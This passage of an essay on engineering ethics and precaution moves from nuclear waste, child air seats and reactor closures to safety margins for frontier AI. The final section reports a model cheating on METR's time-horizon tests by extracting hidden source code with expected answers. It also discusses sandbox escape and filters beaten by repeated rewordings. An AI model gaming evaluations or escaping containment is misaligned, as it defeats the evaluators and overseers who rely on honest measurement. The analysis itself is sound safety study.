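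Steel's reply shows that a precautionary rule can be coherent, but only if its supporters give up the versions that Sunstein attacked. Both of Steel's requirements leave room for disagreement over how much harm should trigger the rule. A consistency check can also catch only side effects that somebody has thought of, so a regulator who has never considered coal smoke will find the ban on nuclear plants consistent.

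*On the Limits of the Precautionary Principle* counts Gardiner's and Steel's rules among those that can conflict with standard cost-benefit analysis. The conflict is partly intended, since such rules are meant for cases in which nobody has reliable probabilities to put into the analysis.

### Engineering as an experiment on the public

Even when safety cannot be proved in advance, a technology can be released under conditions. In *Ethics in Engineering*, a textbook first published in 1983, the philosopher Mike Martin and the engineer Roland Schinzinger describe engineering as an experiment on the public. Engineers put a product into use without knowing everything it will do, and they learn the rest from what happens to the people who use it or live near it.

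Medical researchers have to tell their subjects about the risks and get their consent, and Martin and Schinzinger argue that engineers have a similar duty to the public. People should get the information a rational person would need, in a form they can understand. Where engineers can't identify everyone affected, a group with similar interests, concerns and exposure to the risk can consent on their behalf. Engineers must also keep monitoring a product after it goes into use, since otherwise they would learn nothing from the experiment.

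The Dutch philosopher Ibo van de Poel (2015), in *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology*, also treats the introduction of new technology as an experiment, but doubts that we can rely so heavily on informed consent. The risk from nanoparticles in sunscreen falls mostly on the person who wears it, who can choose another brand. An explosion at a chemical plant would affect everyone nearby, and if each neighbour had to consent, any one of them could veto the plant however much good it did. If approval by a majority of a representative group were enough, the outvoted minority would not really have consented. And with a new technology, the information a rational person would need may not exist yet.

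### Van de Poel's sixteen conditions

Van de Poel calls a technology experimental if people have little experience of operating it. A bridge of a known design is not experimental. Nuclear power is partly experimental, because engineers have run reactors for decades but have very little experience of storing waste for as long as 10,000 years.

Van de Poel begins from a dilemma described by David Collingridge, a British writer on technology policy. While a technology is new, people can still change it easily but don't know what its effects will be. By the time they know, it may be too entrenched to change. Van de Poel's answer is to introduce the technology gradually and adjust it along the way.

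To work out what conditions such an experiment should meet, he went through three codes for research on human subjects, including the Nuremberg Code, which followed the trial of Nazi doctors. He sorted their articles under four principles from medical ethics and adapted them to technology.

| Principle | Conditions |
|---|---|
| Avoiding harm | Try other reasonable ways of learning about the risks first; monitor; be able and willing to adapt or stop; contain risks as far as reasonably possible; scale up gradually; stay flexible and avoid getting locked in; do not weaken society's resilience |
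| Doing good | Have reason to expect social benefits; make clear who is responsible for what |
| Autonomy | Inform those affected; get approval from democratically legitimate bodies; give those affected influence over the experiment; let them withdraw |
| Justice | Exclude vulnerable people, give them extra protection or make sure they particularly benefit; share hazards and benefits fairly; make harm reversible or, if that is impossible, compensate for it |

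Medical codes require the expected benefits to outweigh the risks. Van de Poel requires only a reasonable expectation of benefit, because nobody knows enough about a new technology to compare the two. This condition is easy to meet, so most of the protection has to come from monitoring, containment and gradual growth.

Each condition holds unless there is a stronger moral reason against it, and van de Poel intends the list as a framework for argument, not a checklist. Two people could therefore accept all sixteen conditions and still disagree about whether to go ahead.

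### A nuclear waste store in New Mexico

The Waste Isolation Pilot Plant, about 650 metres down in a bed of salt in New Mexico, has stored waste from the American nuclear weapons programme since 1999. In February 2014 a drum burst underground because workers at Los Alamos had packed the waste with an organic cat litter that reacted with it. A monitor detected radiation and the ventilation switched to filters, so only a little escaped to the surface. About twenty workers received low doses. The site stopped taking waste and reopened nearly three years later.

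This part of the experiment went fairly well by van de Poel's conditions for avoiding harm. There was a monitor, the filters contained most of the release, and the managers were able to stop. They also learned about a danger in how drums were packed and could change the rules to address it. But the first fifteen years are only 0.15 percent of the 10,000 years for which American regulators require the site to contain its waste, and they provide little evidence about the rest.

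Two of the conditions also conflict. Salt slowly flows under pressure and will eventually close around the drums, which is a large part of why engineers chose it. The better the salt seals the waste in, the harder it is to remove the waste if the site turns out to be a mistake. A store that people could easily reopen would be more flexible, but somebody would have to guard it.

### People who cannot consent

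Congress set the site aside for waste in 1992, which gave it democratic approval, and workers who dislike the risk can resign. But the area has oil and gas, and in 3,000 years somebody might drill through the salt without knowing what is there, having had no chance to be informed, vote or withdraw.

Martin and Schinzinger's proxy doesn't solve this problem, because nobody alive today has the same exposure to the risk. Van de Poel's conditions on justice fit better, since people can protect future generations without their consent, for example by burying waste deeply and marking the site. But compensation would require an institution that lasts as long as the danger. If consent were essential, leaving the waste on the surface would also be unjustified, since later generations haven't agreed to that.

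### Harm that spreads and stays

*The Need for Governance by Experimentation*, which applies van de Poel's approach to biofuels, notes that calling something an experiment suggests that people can stop it, adjust it or withdraw. With CFCs, these options were limited. Countries agreed in 1987 to cut production, but the gases already in the air last for decades, and scientists do not expect the ozone layer to recover fully until after the middle of this century. Nobody could withdraw, because everyone shares the same atmosphere. Fair compensation would also have been hard to arrange, since the harm fell on people in every country.

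According to *Editors' Overview*, the introduction to a collection of papers on technology as experiment, the philosopher Peter Kroes argues that control in the usual scientific sense loses its meaning in systems made up of people and machines. Unlike a laboratory scientist, who can isolate a sample and end the test, a government that allows a new product does not control how people will use it or what effects it will have.

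Van de Poel requires hazards to be contained only as far as reasonably possible, which leaves open what to do when they can hardly be contained at all. Taleb and colleagues have a clearer rule for those cases, which is to keep experiments local, where people can learn from a failure, and refuse any that could ruin the whole system. The two positions are fairly compatible if people can tell in advance which harms will stay local.

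### Evidence that only use can supply

Some evidence of safety comes only from use. Suppose a new product seriously harms 1 user in 10,000. A trial with 3,000 people has only a 26 percent chance of revealing even one case, so the maker could honestly report that its trial found no serious harm. If the maker then sells the product to 10 million people at once, about 1,000 of them will be seriously harmed. If it sells to 30,000 people first and waits, it can expect about three cases and has a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one.

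A strict rule that the maker must prove safety first would block this product, but it would also block a harmless one, because the two look much the same before wide use. Gradual introduction can show which one is harmful, as long as somebody is watching for harm and can link it to the product.

It works much less well if the harm takes a long time to appear. The cancers that asbestos causes often develop thirty or more years after exposure. A maker who doubled sales every year and saw no illness would have a thousand times as many customers after ten years.

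Small trials can also miss harm that appears only at a large scale. CFCs passed the obvious tests because they were neither flammable nor very poisonous. Testing a few thousand spray cans could not have revealed damage to the ozone layer. Chemists warned of the damage on the basis of theory, but the theory was incomplete, and they expected the ozone to thin gradually. In 1985, more than a decade after the warning, British scientists reported that spring ozone over part of Antarctica had already fallen by about a third.

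## The argument that refusing a hard trade-off is itself a choice

While a regulator waits for evidence that a new device is safe, the harm it is meant to reduce continues. Suppose trains hit cars at a country level crossing and kill two people a year. An engineer offers an automatic barrier that would probably prevent most of these deaths, but nobody has used it before. If it stuck open after drivers had come to rely on it, it could cause a worse accident. The railway prefers not to take the risk and leaves the crossing as it is.

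Critics of this kind of caution argue in three steps:

1. The present state also causes harm.
2. Declining to decide leaves the present state in place.
3. Whoever could have changed it therefore answers for that harm too.

The first two steps are factual, and the railway can check them against its accident records. The third is a moral claim, and most of the disagreement is about it. Sunstein's objection that a strong precautionary rule forbids every option, including inaction, depends only on the first two steps.

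### From Clifford's ship to the death penalty

In 1877 the English mathematician William Clifford imagined a shipowner who talks himself out of his doubts about an old ship and sends it to sea full of emigrants. The ship sinks, and Clifford holds the owner guilty of their deaths. He argues that the owner would have been just as guilty if the ship had arrived, because he had no right to believe it was safe. Clifford concluded that it is always wrong to believe something on insufficient evidence.

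The American philosopher William James, in *The Will to Believe* (1896), replied that people can't wait for sufficient evidence on some questions. He called an option forced if there is no way to avoid choosing. Princeton University's account of his argument, also titled *The Will to Believe*, explains that a choice between doing something now and not doing it now is always forced, because declining amounts to choosing not to do it. When evidence cannot settle a forced and important question, James wrote, leaving it open "is itself a passional decision", one that comes from feeling. By contrast, a chemist with inconclusive results can leave the question open and has lost only time.

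James was mainly defending religious belief, but his point about forced options applies better to engineering. A person can suspend judgment about a claim, but a railway has to either put a barrier at a crossing or leave it without one. The railway can install the barrier without believing that it is safe, and so act without certainty, as James allows, while withholding belief until it has enough evidence, as Clifford requires. For Clifford's shipowner, having someone inspect the hull would have been better than either trusting the ship or scrapping it.

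The American legal scholars Guido Calabresi and Philip Bobbitt applied a similar idea to governments in *Tragic Choices* (1978). Most of their examples come from medical technology, according to the book's Kirkus review. In the 1960s hospitals had too few kidney machines, and committees chose which patients would get one. But whoever decided how many machines to buy had already settled roughly how many patients would die. Calabresi and Bobbitt called the decision about how many to buy the first-order decision and the choice among patients the second-order one. A government can make the first-order decision without any debate, by leaving last year's budget unchanged.

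Sunstein and Vermeule (2006), in *Is Capital Punishment Morally Required?*, took the argument much further. If executions deter murder, they wrote, a state that refuses to execute murderers is trading lives for lives, and respect for life may require the death penalty. In their working paper, they cited evidence that each execution prevents eighteen or more murders, and concluded that refusal "condemns numerous innocent people to death". They considered the distinction between acts and omissions misleading for a government, which they called "a special kind of moral agent", because leaving a danger alone is one of the policies it can choose.

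The evidence that executions deter murder turned out to be poor. *No, Capital Punishment is Not Morally Required* (Steiker, 2005) called the studies "highly suspect". In 2012 a committee of the US National Research Council advised against using such research to set policy, because it did not show whether executions raise, lower or have no effect on the murder rate. Anyone who claims that refusal leads to deaths has to provide evidence, as does anyone who claims that a device is dangerous.

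### Putting a value on a prevented death

Engineers who make such trade-offs openly need some way to compare lives with money. Great Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), publishes a figure for this. Its *Appraisal values or 'unit costs'* puts the cost of a death at work at £2,264,000 in 2025 prices. About £1.7 million of this is the human cost, and the rest covers costs such as lost output and legal expenses.

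The human cost can be understood as the sum of what many people would each pay to reduce a small risk. It is not a price at which anybody would agree to die. If 100,000 people would each pay £17 to lower their own chance of dying by 1 in 100,000, together they would pay £1.7 million to prevent, on average, one death among them. Economists commonly estimate such values from surveys or from the extra pay in dangerous jobs, and critics have disputed both the methods and the results.

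A company that dislikes putting a value on life still does so when it chooses which safety measures to fund. If it pays £1 million for a measure that prevents one death and turns down another that would prevent one death for £5 million, it has in effect valued a life at between £1 million and £5 million.

British employers must reduce risks as far as is "reasonably practicable". Since a 1949 case about a miner killed when an underground roadway collapsed, courts and regulators have generally taken this to mean that an employer must pay for a safety measure unless the cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. The Office for Nuclear Regulation counts time and trouble as costs, as well as money, but does not consider whether the employer can afford the measure.

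HSE inspectors can divide the cost of a measure by its benefit and compare the result with a "disproportion factor", which is larger for greater risks. HSE's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) checklist* gives the example of a chemical plant with a 1 in 100,000 chance of exploding each year and a remaining life of 25 years. An explosion could kill 20 people, injure 140 badly, 40 of them permanently, and slightly injure 200. The chance of an explosion over the plant's life is 1 in 4,000, so eliminating it is worth:

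| Harm avoided | People | Current value per person | Benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 20 | £2,264,000 | £11,320 |
| Injuries with at least a week off work | 140 | £45,600 | £1,596 |
| Slight injuries | 200 | £1,300 | £65 |

The total is about £13,000. It should be somewhat higher, since the current average for long absences is too low for a permanent disability. HSE thinks a factor above 10 is unlikely in this case, so the company might have to spend up to about £130,000 to eliminate the risk. It would probably have to buy a £100,000 pressure-relief system that did so, but not a £1 million one.

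HSE does not let companies use such a calculation to avoid established good practice or to justify an intolerable risk. The inputs can be uncertain by a factor of three or more, so a company that turned down a £300,000 measure on these figures would not have made a convincing case. The chance of an explosion is also a calculated probability and has the same weaknesses as other such figures.

The factor of 10 favours the people at risk. This is easier to defend if the company keeps the profits from the plant while its workers and neighbours face the danger. But the factor also makes projects more expensive, and in *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* the economist John Fingleton proposed that the British government drop the word "grossly". *A proportionate approach to health & safety risk*, a commentary by the law firm Burges Salmon, says the new test would be what is proportionate to the level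 of risk, and that it follows a judge's remark that gross disproportion was "an unjustified gloss" on the law. The prime minister accepted the review's recommendations in principle and promised to carry them out within two years (Burges Salmon, *Unlocking the future*). The trade union Prospect replied in *Time to stop talking and start acting* that the existing rule is already "about finding a balance".

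If "proportionate" meant a factor of 1, the most the chemical company would have to spend would fall from £130,000 to £13,000. The review proposes a broader judgement than a fixed ratio, so the real change would probably be smaller.

### Babies on laps

In the United States, a child under two can fly on an adult's lap. The National Transportation Safety Board wanted the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to require a proper restraint. The FAA agreed that babies are safer in one, but in 2005 it abandoned work on such a rule. The FAA's *Child Restraint Systems* (2005) explains that a restraint needs a seat, airlines would probably charge for the seat, and some families would then drive instead. Driving is more dangerous than flying, so more people would die in total.

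The FAA's *Update of Safety Benefits & Tradeoffs* (2011) estimates the effects of requiring child seats for babies on planes. Tickets for an average family would cost 45 percent more. The FAA assumed that a third of the affected families would drive instead on trips under 500 miles, falling to 5 percent on trips of 1,000 to 1,500 miles. Over ten years, families would switch 11.3 million trips to the road, about 14 percent of the total, and drive 6.4 billion extra miles. At the FAA's estimate of 11.3 deaths per billion miles for careful drivers on interstate highways, the extra driving would cause 72 deaths, while the rule might save one baby. The FAA had found only three deaths in the previous 32 years that a child seat would have prevented, and none in the last 17.

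The share of families who would drive is a guess, but on the FAA's other figures the rule would cause more deaths than it prevented if only 0.2 percent of them drove. Using a different method, the paediatrician Thomas Newman and his colleagues estimated that the rule would save about four babies in ten years and do more harm than good if over 5 to 10 percent of families drove, according to *Airline infant safety seat rule could cause more deaths than it prevents* (University of California, San Francisco, 2003). One reason their threshold is so much higher is that they expected the rule to save four times as many babies as the FAA did. They calculated that even if nobody drove, each life saved would cost $1.3 billion at $200 a ticket.

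NTSB staff rejected the argument about driving in *Analysis of Diversion to Automobile* (2004). They pointed out that passengers have to stow a bag for take-off but may hold a child of the same weight. They also noted that deaths of children under five in road vehicles fell from 539 to 472 between 2000 and 2002, even though the number of domestic air passengers fell by 56 million.

This comparison could not have detected the effect the FAA predicted. Seventy-two deaths in ten years is about seven a year, perhaps two of them babies. Chance alone can easily change an annual total of around 500 by 20. Road deaths among children were also falling for other reasons, including better use of child seats in cars. The staff had a stronger argument when they complained that nobody had measured how many families would switch.

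About 150 people and organisations had sent the FAA comments on the proposal, and the overwhelming majority wanted child seats to be compulsory. In an editorial on Newman's study, the public health researcher David Bishai suggested that road deaths get less attention because, although babies in car crashes "do not crash and die statistically", their names and photographs will not haunt anyone in aviation safety.

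Bishai also supported a way to avoid much of the trade-off. Airlines could supply child seats and put families next to empty seats at no extra charge. About a quarter of airline seats were empty in 2003, but only about a sixth were empty by 2011.

### Reactors closed after Fukushima

After the Fukushima accident in March 2011, Germany immediately shut down nearly half its nuclear reactors and decided to close the rest by 2022. The economists Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschenes and Akshaya Jha estimated how other power plants would have run if the reactors had stayed open, and concluded that coal plants and imports had replaced most of the lost electricity. Fossil fuel plants produced about 15 percent more electricity than they otherwise would have, according to *The costs of nuclear phase-out in Germany* from the Toulouse School of Economics.

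*Nuclear Energy Saves Lives* (2020), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, quotes a working paper's estimate that Germany's nuclear phase-out caused 1,100 extra deaths a year, mostly from coal smoke, and cost $12 billion a year in total. The version published later, *The private and external costs of Germany's nuclear phase-out*, gives a lower cost of €3 billion to €8 billion a year, still mostly from air pollution. *The German Nuclear Phase-Out* (2026), by WePlanet, a group that campaigns for nuclear power, puts the premature deaths at 24,000, or about 1,600 a year if that covers the fifteen years since the first closures.

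Nobody can identify the individuals who died, so researchers estimate the extra pollution and multiply it by a death rate from other studies. An error in either changes the result. The harm depended on what replaced the reactors. If Germany had closed coal plants first and the reactors last, it would have avoided much of the harm.

Still, it is hard to defend the closures on safety grounds alone. To outweigh 1,100 deaths a year, the closures would have to prevent an accident that killed 110,000 people once a century. Even if the true figure is a fifth of the estimate, the accident would still have to kill 22,000 people. Many Germans also had other reasons for wanting the reactors closed, such as nuclear waste.

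After the Fukushima accident, Japan shut down all its reactors, and electricity prices rose as power companies burned more fossil fuel. Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi (2019), in *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle*, found that the higher prices led people to use less electricity and that more of them died in very cold weather. They concluded that the shutdown had killed more people than the accident. In a later brief, Neidell and colleagues counted 1,232 deaths from the evacuation and a projected 130 from radiation. They estimated that deaths from higher prices would exceed this total within about four years, if their results from the areas they studied hold for the whole country.

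But closing other reactors could not undo the accident, so the shutdown should be weighed against the accidents it might have prevented. By the researchers' figures, it would have saved lives overall only if it prevented a disaster as deadly as Fukushima about every four years, or a much worse one less often. That seems unlikely over the long run. In 2011, though, nobody knew how well the other plants would survive a large tsunami, so a short shutdown for inspections is much easier to defend than one that lasted years. About 90% of the deaths attributed to the accident came from the evacuation, which was also a precaution.

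### Why inaction feels safer

Psychologists have found that many people judge harm from acting more harshly than equal or greater harm from not acting, a tendency known as omission bias. In 1990 Ilana Ritov and Jonathan Baron asked students to imagine a disease that would kill 10 in 10,000 children. A vaccine would prevent the disease but could kill some children. A parent who cared only about survival would accept any vaccine that killed fewer than 10 in 10,000, but many students would accept only a much lower death rate from the vaccine.

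Ritov and Baron also told some students that all the deaths from the vaccine would occur among children with a particular vulnerability, and that no test for it was available. The overall risk was the same, but the students became even more reluctant to vaccinate. It usually makes sense to find out whether a child is vulnerable before giving a vaccine. The students seem to have followed that rule even when nobody could find out and waiting had no benefit.

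Later results are mixed. In 2003 Terry Connolly and Jochen Reb found little sign of omission bias in vaccination decisions and suggested that the original way of asking had exaggerated it. Baron and Ritov answered with new experiments in which many but not all people showed it. In 2020 researchers in Hong Kong repeated a related experiment from 1991. In one of its stories, a tennis player wants his opponent to eat something that will make him ill. Participants judged him more harshly if he recommended the dish than if he kept quiet while the opponent ordered it. A 2022 review by some of the same researchers found omission bias on average, with large differences between studies.

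This is a bias only if acting is no worse than failing to act. Many philosophers would say that acting is worse in the tennis story. The vaccine is a better example of a mistake, because the same child faces both risks and is no better off dying of the disease than of the vaccine.

People can also object to the weighing itself. The psychologist Philip Tetlock uses the term "taboo trade-off" for weighing a sacred value, such as a child's life, against money. In an experiment he and his colleagues published in 2000, participants read about a hospital administrator who could spend a million dollars on a boy's liver transplant or on other hospital needs. Those other needs could also include people's lives, but participants thought worse of the administrator if he took a long time to decide, even if he then saved the boy. When he had to choose between two children, they thought better of him for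 taking longer. An engineer who carefully works out what a safety measure is worth can therefore look worse than one who rejects the question at once.

### Counting the harm of refusal

The argument about refusal shows that refusing has consequences, but not that acting is better. Suppose the railway thinks that over ten years the untested barrier has a 95 percent chance of bringing a benefit of 100 and a 5 percent chance of causing a loss of 3,000, in any unit where zero means that nobody is better or worse off. The expected value of installing it is 0.95 × 100 − 0.05 × 3,000, or −55.

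If the present crossing is harmless, refusing the barrier scores 0, and the railway should refuse it. If the crossing causes harm of 80 over the same ten years, refusing scores −80, and installing the barrier is better even though its expected value is negative.

This assumes that the benefit of 100 does not already include the relief from the present harm. If it does, also subtracting 80 for refusal counts the same deaths twice. Advocates of a new device can easily make this mistake.

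The result is also sensitive to the 5 percent figure, which an engineer with no service record could hardly tell from 6 percent. The barrier is worth installing if the chance of the large loss is below about 3.2 percent when compared with a harmless crossing, or below about 5.8 percent when compared with the harmful one.

The railway can also test the barrier first. Suppose a test costs 10, never rejects a good barrier and catches 80 percent of bad ones. The chance of installing a bad barrier falls from 5 percent to 1 percent. If the present crossing is harmless, the expected value is 95 − 30 − 10, or 55. If the crossing does harm, the value is slightly lower, because the railway has to keep it in the 4 percent of cases where the test finds a fault.

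| | Present crossing harmless | Present crossing costs 80 |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse | 0 | −80 |
| Install untested | −55 | −55 |
| Test first | +55 | +52 |

The last row leaves out harm during the test. If testing takes one of the ten years, the people at the harmful crossing suffer a tenth of the harm of 80 and wait a year for the benefits, which lowers the value from 52 to about 35. Installing the barrier untested would be the better option only if the test took more than six of the ten years.

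Testing comes out ahead because the test is cheap and catches most faults. If it caught only 10 percent of bad barriers, testing would give −50 with a harmless crossing, and the railway would do better to refuse. If only widespread use could reveal the fault, as with the ozone damage from spray cans, there might be no useful test to run.

### Doing harm and allowing it

An expected value calculation gives the same weight to a death the railway causes as to one it fails to prevent. Many moral philosophers reject this. In 1967 the English philosopher Philippa Foot compared two cases. In one, a doctor has only enough of a drug to save either one patient who needs all of it or five who each need a fifth. Most people think the doctor should save the five. In the other, the only way to save several people is to kill a healthy person and make a serum from the body. Most people think this would be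 wrong, although it would also result in fewer deaths. Foot concluded that the duty not to injure people is stronger than the duty to help them.

If she is right, the third step of the argument about refusal needs more support. The railway may well be responsible for the deaths at the old crossing, but not necessarily as responsible as it would be for deaths caused by a barrier it installed. The argument would also make each of us responsible for a vast number of harms that we could prevent but don't.

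Defenders can limit the claim to people whose job is to deal with the danger. A stranger who drives past the crossing has no particular duty to improve it, but the railway is hardly a bystander, since it runs the trains that hit the cars. Sunstein and Vermeule argue similarly about governments. Steiker answers that a government's special duties do not make a murder it failed to deter morally equivalent to an execution, because the state intends the execution but not the murder. *Killing in Good Conscience*, another reply to Sunstein and Vermeule, objects that their logic would also justify other state injustices that promised a better overall result.

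Steiker's point about deliberate killing has less force for engineers, because a railway does not intend anyone to die whether it installs a barrier or leaves the crossing alone. The remaining objection is that the barrier would create a new danger, possibly to people who were safe before, which could justify giving extra weight to harm from the barrier. If the railway counted such harm double, for example, installing the untested barrier would score −205, far worse than the harmful crossing. Testing first would score 22 and still be the best option.

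It isn't always clear which option counts as acting. The German government closed running reactors, and smoke from the coal burned instead killed people. If doing harm is worse than allowing it, this should count against the closures. Yet many people would call closing a reactor the cautious choice. The FAA's case is unclear in another way, because a rule on child seats would kill nobody directly. Parents would decide to drive instead of fly, and other drivers might cause some of the crashes.

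### Who bears the risk, and who decides

Adding up gains and losses hides who gains and who loses. In the vaccine experiment, the same child faces both risks. At the chemical plant, the owners and customers gain while the workers and neighbours could die. A total of +55 does not help a family that lives beside the crossing, never drives over it and could die if a derailed train hit their house.

Refusal doesn't distribute harm fairly either. The Germans who breathed more coal smoke had not agreed to it, and many of them had never lived near a reactor. Hansson has suggested that people may be exposed to a risk only as part of a fair system of risk-taking that works to their advantage, a condition that could apply to both options. A neighbour of one plant might accept its dangers if people elsewhere accept similar dangers for goods the neighbour uses. But someone who lives near several plants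 and can afford few of their products would have good reason to object. Companies can also pay compensation, though only to survivors, or spend more on protecting the people who gain least.

Even an engineer who has judged the risks correctly may have no right to choose for others. Nobody elected the engineer, and the people at risk may not have given the consent that a medical experiment would require. Official values like HSE's partly address this problem, because a public body sets them openly and engineers don't have to invent their own price for a neighbour's life. The FAA had legal authority over child seats and invited comments before it decided, but its decision went against what nearly all the commenters wanted.

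An engineer's lack of authority to impose the barrier on drivers is not a reason to drop the idea, however, because the engineer usually has no authority to reject it for them either. The engineer can put the decision to the railway and its regulator, explain how the barrier might fail, and estimate how many people will die at the crossing while they decide and what a trial would cost.

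## Whether powerful AI systems can have safety margins and track records

The engineer at the level crossing knows what a barrier is for and which trains will pass it, but developers of general AI models know much less about what their products will do. A general AI model, like the ones behind OpenAI's ChatGPT, runs on billions of numbers that a training process has adjusted, not on rules that a programmer wrote for each task. The same model can answer a medical question, write software or act as an agent that carries out a long job by running programs and using websites. AI companies have borrowed several precautions from engineering, but they lack some of the conditions that make those precautions work for bridges and aircraft.

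### Load and strength in an AI model

The analogy works best for containment. Developers train and test models in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment meant to keep a model away from other systems. The load on the sandbox is the skill and persistence with which a model tries to get out, and the sandbox's strength is how much of this it can withstand. Its failure modes are the possible ways out, such as a software flaw or a forgotten network connection. The analogy also fits misuse fairly well. The load is the effort people put into getting dangerous help, and the strength is how much effort the model's refusals and filters can withstand.

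Even when nobody is attacking it, a model may do something its user never wanted, such as deleting files or hiding a mistake. The load is then harder to identify.

An engineer can calculate a rod's strength from its diameter and the yield stress of the steel, but nobody can calculate from a model's design how much effort it would take to defeat its safeguards. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) finds that the field lacks a stable scientific consensus, and points out that a model's capabilities depend on how people prompt it and which tools they connect to it. Connecting an old model to a payment system, for example, changes what can go wrong even though the model stays the same.

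Unlike wind on a bridge, people who want to misuse a model look for its weak points. Suppose a filter stops 99 of every 100 ways of wording a dangerous request. A user who tries one wording at random has a 1 percent chance of getting through, while a user who tries 300 has a 95 percent chance. Once somebody publishes a wording that works, anyone can copy it. In *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, Collman, Rogero and Brewer make the same point about cybersecurity, where covering 99 percent of the ways in can mean stopping only 1 percent of attacks. They write for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that opposes building AI far more capable than people.

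One advantage models have over steel is that every copy is the same, so there are no weak batches, and testers can run thousands of copies at little cost. But this also means that a flaw in one copy is in all of them.

### Four levels of access to evidence

*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) classifies safety decisions by the evidence people can get before they have to decide. This depends mainly on whether the system exists yet and whether anyone can observe and test it.

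| Level | The system | Available evidence | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Exists, and engineers can test it directly | Measurements of the system itself | A steel rod |
| 2 | Exists, but nobody can test everything it might do | Tests over a limited range, similar systems, past operation | An AI model now in use |
| 3 | Does not exist yet, but is of a known kind | Predecessors, components, accepted theory | The next model in a series |
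| 4 | Has no precedent | Analogy, historical comparisons, theoretical argument | Superintelligence |

Barrett and colleagues themselves put superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, on level 4. The other examples follow from their definitions, though present models fit level 2 only loosely. At level 2, engineers normally have a mature theory for extending test results to untested conditions, such as mechanics for a beam, and AI developers have no comparable theory.

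A decision to train a new model starts at level 3, because the model doesn't exist yet. Licensing authorities in other industries often have to make safety-critical decisions before a system is built, relying on predecessors, evidence about components and well-established theory. An AI developer has predecessors to rely on but little theory. If training might produce abilities that no earlier model had, the decision moves some way towards level 4.

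Barrett and colleagues advise people on levels 3 and 4 to change the system or the decision until they can work on level 2, for example by adding controls or deploying gradually. They tried this on an invented robot manufacturer that wanted to use an AI model throughout the company. They began with an argument from Google DeepMind that its model was not capable of scheming, or secretly working against the people in charge of it, and found objections they couldn't answer. They then narrowed the plan to an agent that writes code for the robots, and added controls. Even then they did not recommend using it, and changed the decision to whether the company should pay for more controls and evidence. The exercise was a role-play without real test data, so it shows that the method can change a decision, but not that the result would be safer.

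### Thresholds and the "cannot rule out" rule

A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability at which a developer has said it will require stronger safeguards. By December 2025, twelve companies had published safety policies, and nine of the policies contained such thresholds, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. Nine policies also said when the company would test its models, typically during training and before and after release.

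Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, tried to build a numerical safety margin into its first policy, in 2023. The policy measured progress in effective compute, the amount of computation used in training, adjusted for better training methods. The company wanted its tests to give a warning while a model would still need six times as much effective compute to become dangerous, and it planned to test again after every fourfold increase. In the worst case, a model just below the warning level could grow almost fourfold before the next test, leaving a margin of about 6/4, or 1.5.

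This happens to equal the aircraft factor, but it is a much weaker margin because nobody had measured how much effective compute separates a harmless model from a dangerous one. An aircraft engineer compares one force with another and can test a wing until it breaks to check the calculation.

OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two capability thresholds: High, which is enough to amplify existing routes to severe harm, and Critical, which is enough to open new ones. A model at the High level needs safeguards before release, and a model at the Critical level also needs them during development.

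OpenAI has applied safeguards before it was sure a model had reached a threshold. In July 2025 it treated its ChatGPT agent as High in biology, although it had no definitive evidence that the agent could help a novice cause severe biological harm. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) similarly describes "treating" three new models as High in both biology and cybersecurity.

In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on August 7, OpenAI applied the rule at the higher level. After testing an unreleased model called Astra for a few days, the company said it could not rule out Critical capability in cybersecurity. One way to reach that level is to find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. OpenAI tightened its security and began monitoring Astra wherever it worked as an agent. On September 1, the company announced in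 *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model had reached the Critical level. Two days later it released Astra with stronger protections, as *Safety overview* (2026) describes.

The rule therefore brought some safeguards forward by 25 days. It also treats doubt as a reason for protection, which is the burden of proof Challenger's engineers needed on the night before the launch. But nobody can say how large a margin it provides. Testers who don't look hard enough for an ability may wrongly think they have ruled it out. The rule also came late for Astra, because Critical capability requires safeguards during development. By August 7 the company had already developed much of the model, and it had to pause internal work that didn't meet the new requirements.

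### One model, three time horizons

A safety margin is useful only if it is larger than the measurement error. METR measures a model's capability by its time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. In June 2026, METR (2026) published an attempt to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on a set of software tasks.

The model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same setup. METR counts it as cheating if a model exploits a flaw in the test or uses a forbidden method instead of solving the task. In one case the model extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. The result depended on how METR scored these attempts:

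| Scoring of cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the reliable range |

The highest figure is about 24 times the lowest. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* compares this to a bathroom scale that shows 130 pounds for a person who is barefoot and over 3,000 when the same person wears boots. METR did not consider any of the figures robust.

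Suppose a company had decided that a time horizon of 100 hours was dangerous. The model would have a margin of nearly 9 using the lowest figure and 1.4 using the middle one, but it would be far past the limit using the highest. By comparison, the three airliner structures that manufacturers broke in tests all failed within about 3 percent of the required load.

Better scoring rules would not entirely solve this. Counting a cheating attempt as a failure hides that the model found a flaw in the test, and finding such flaws may be a dangerous skill. Counting it as a success gives the model credit for a long task it never did. Leaving out cheating attempts removed all the data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative.

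METR still judged that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of other models and could not fully automate AI research. It based this on the long-term trend and on other test scores supplied by OpenAI. This approach is reasonable when the main measurement fails, but it relies on the record of earlier models, so it would work badly for a model that broke with the trend.

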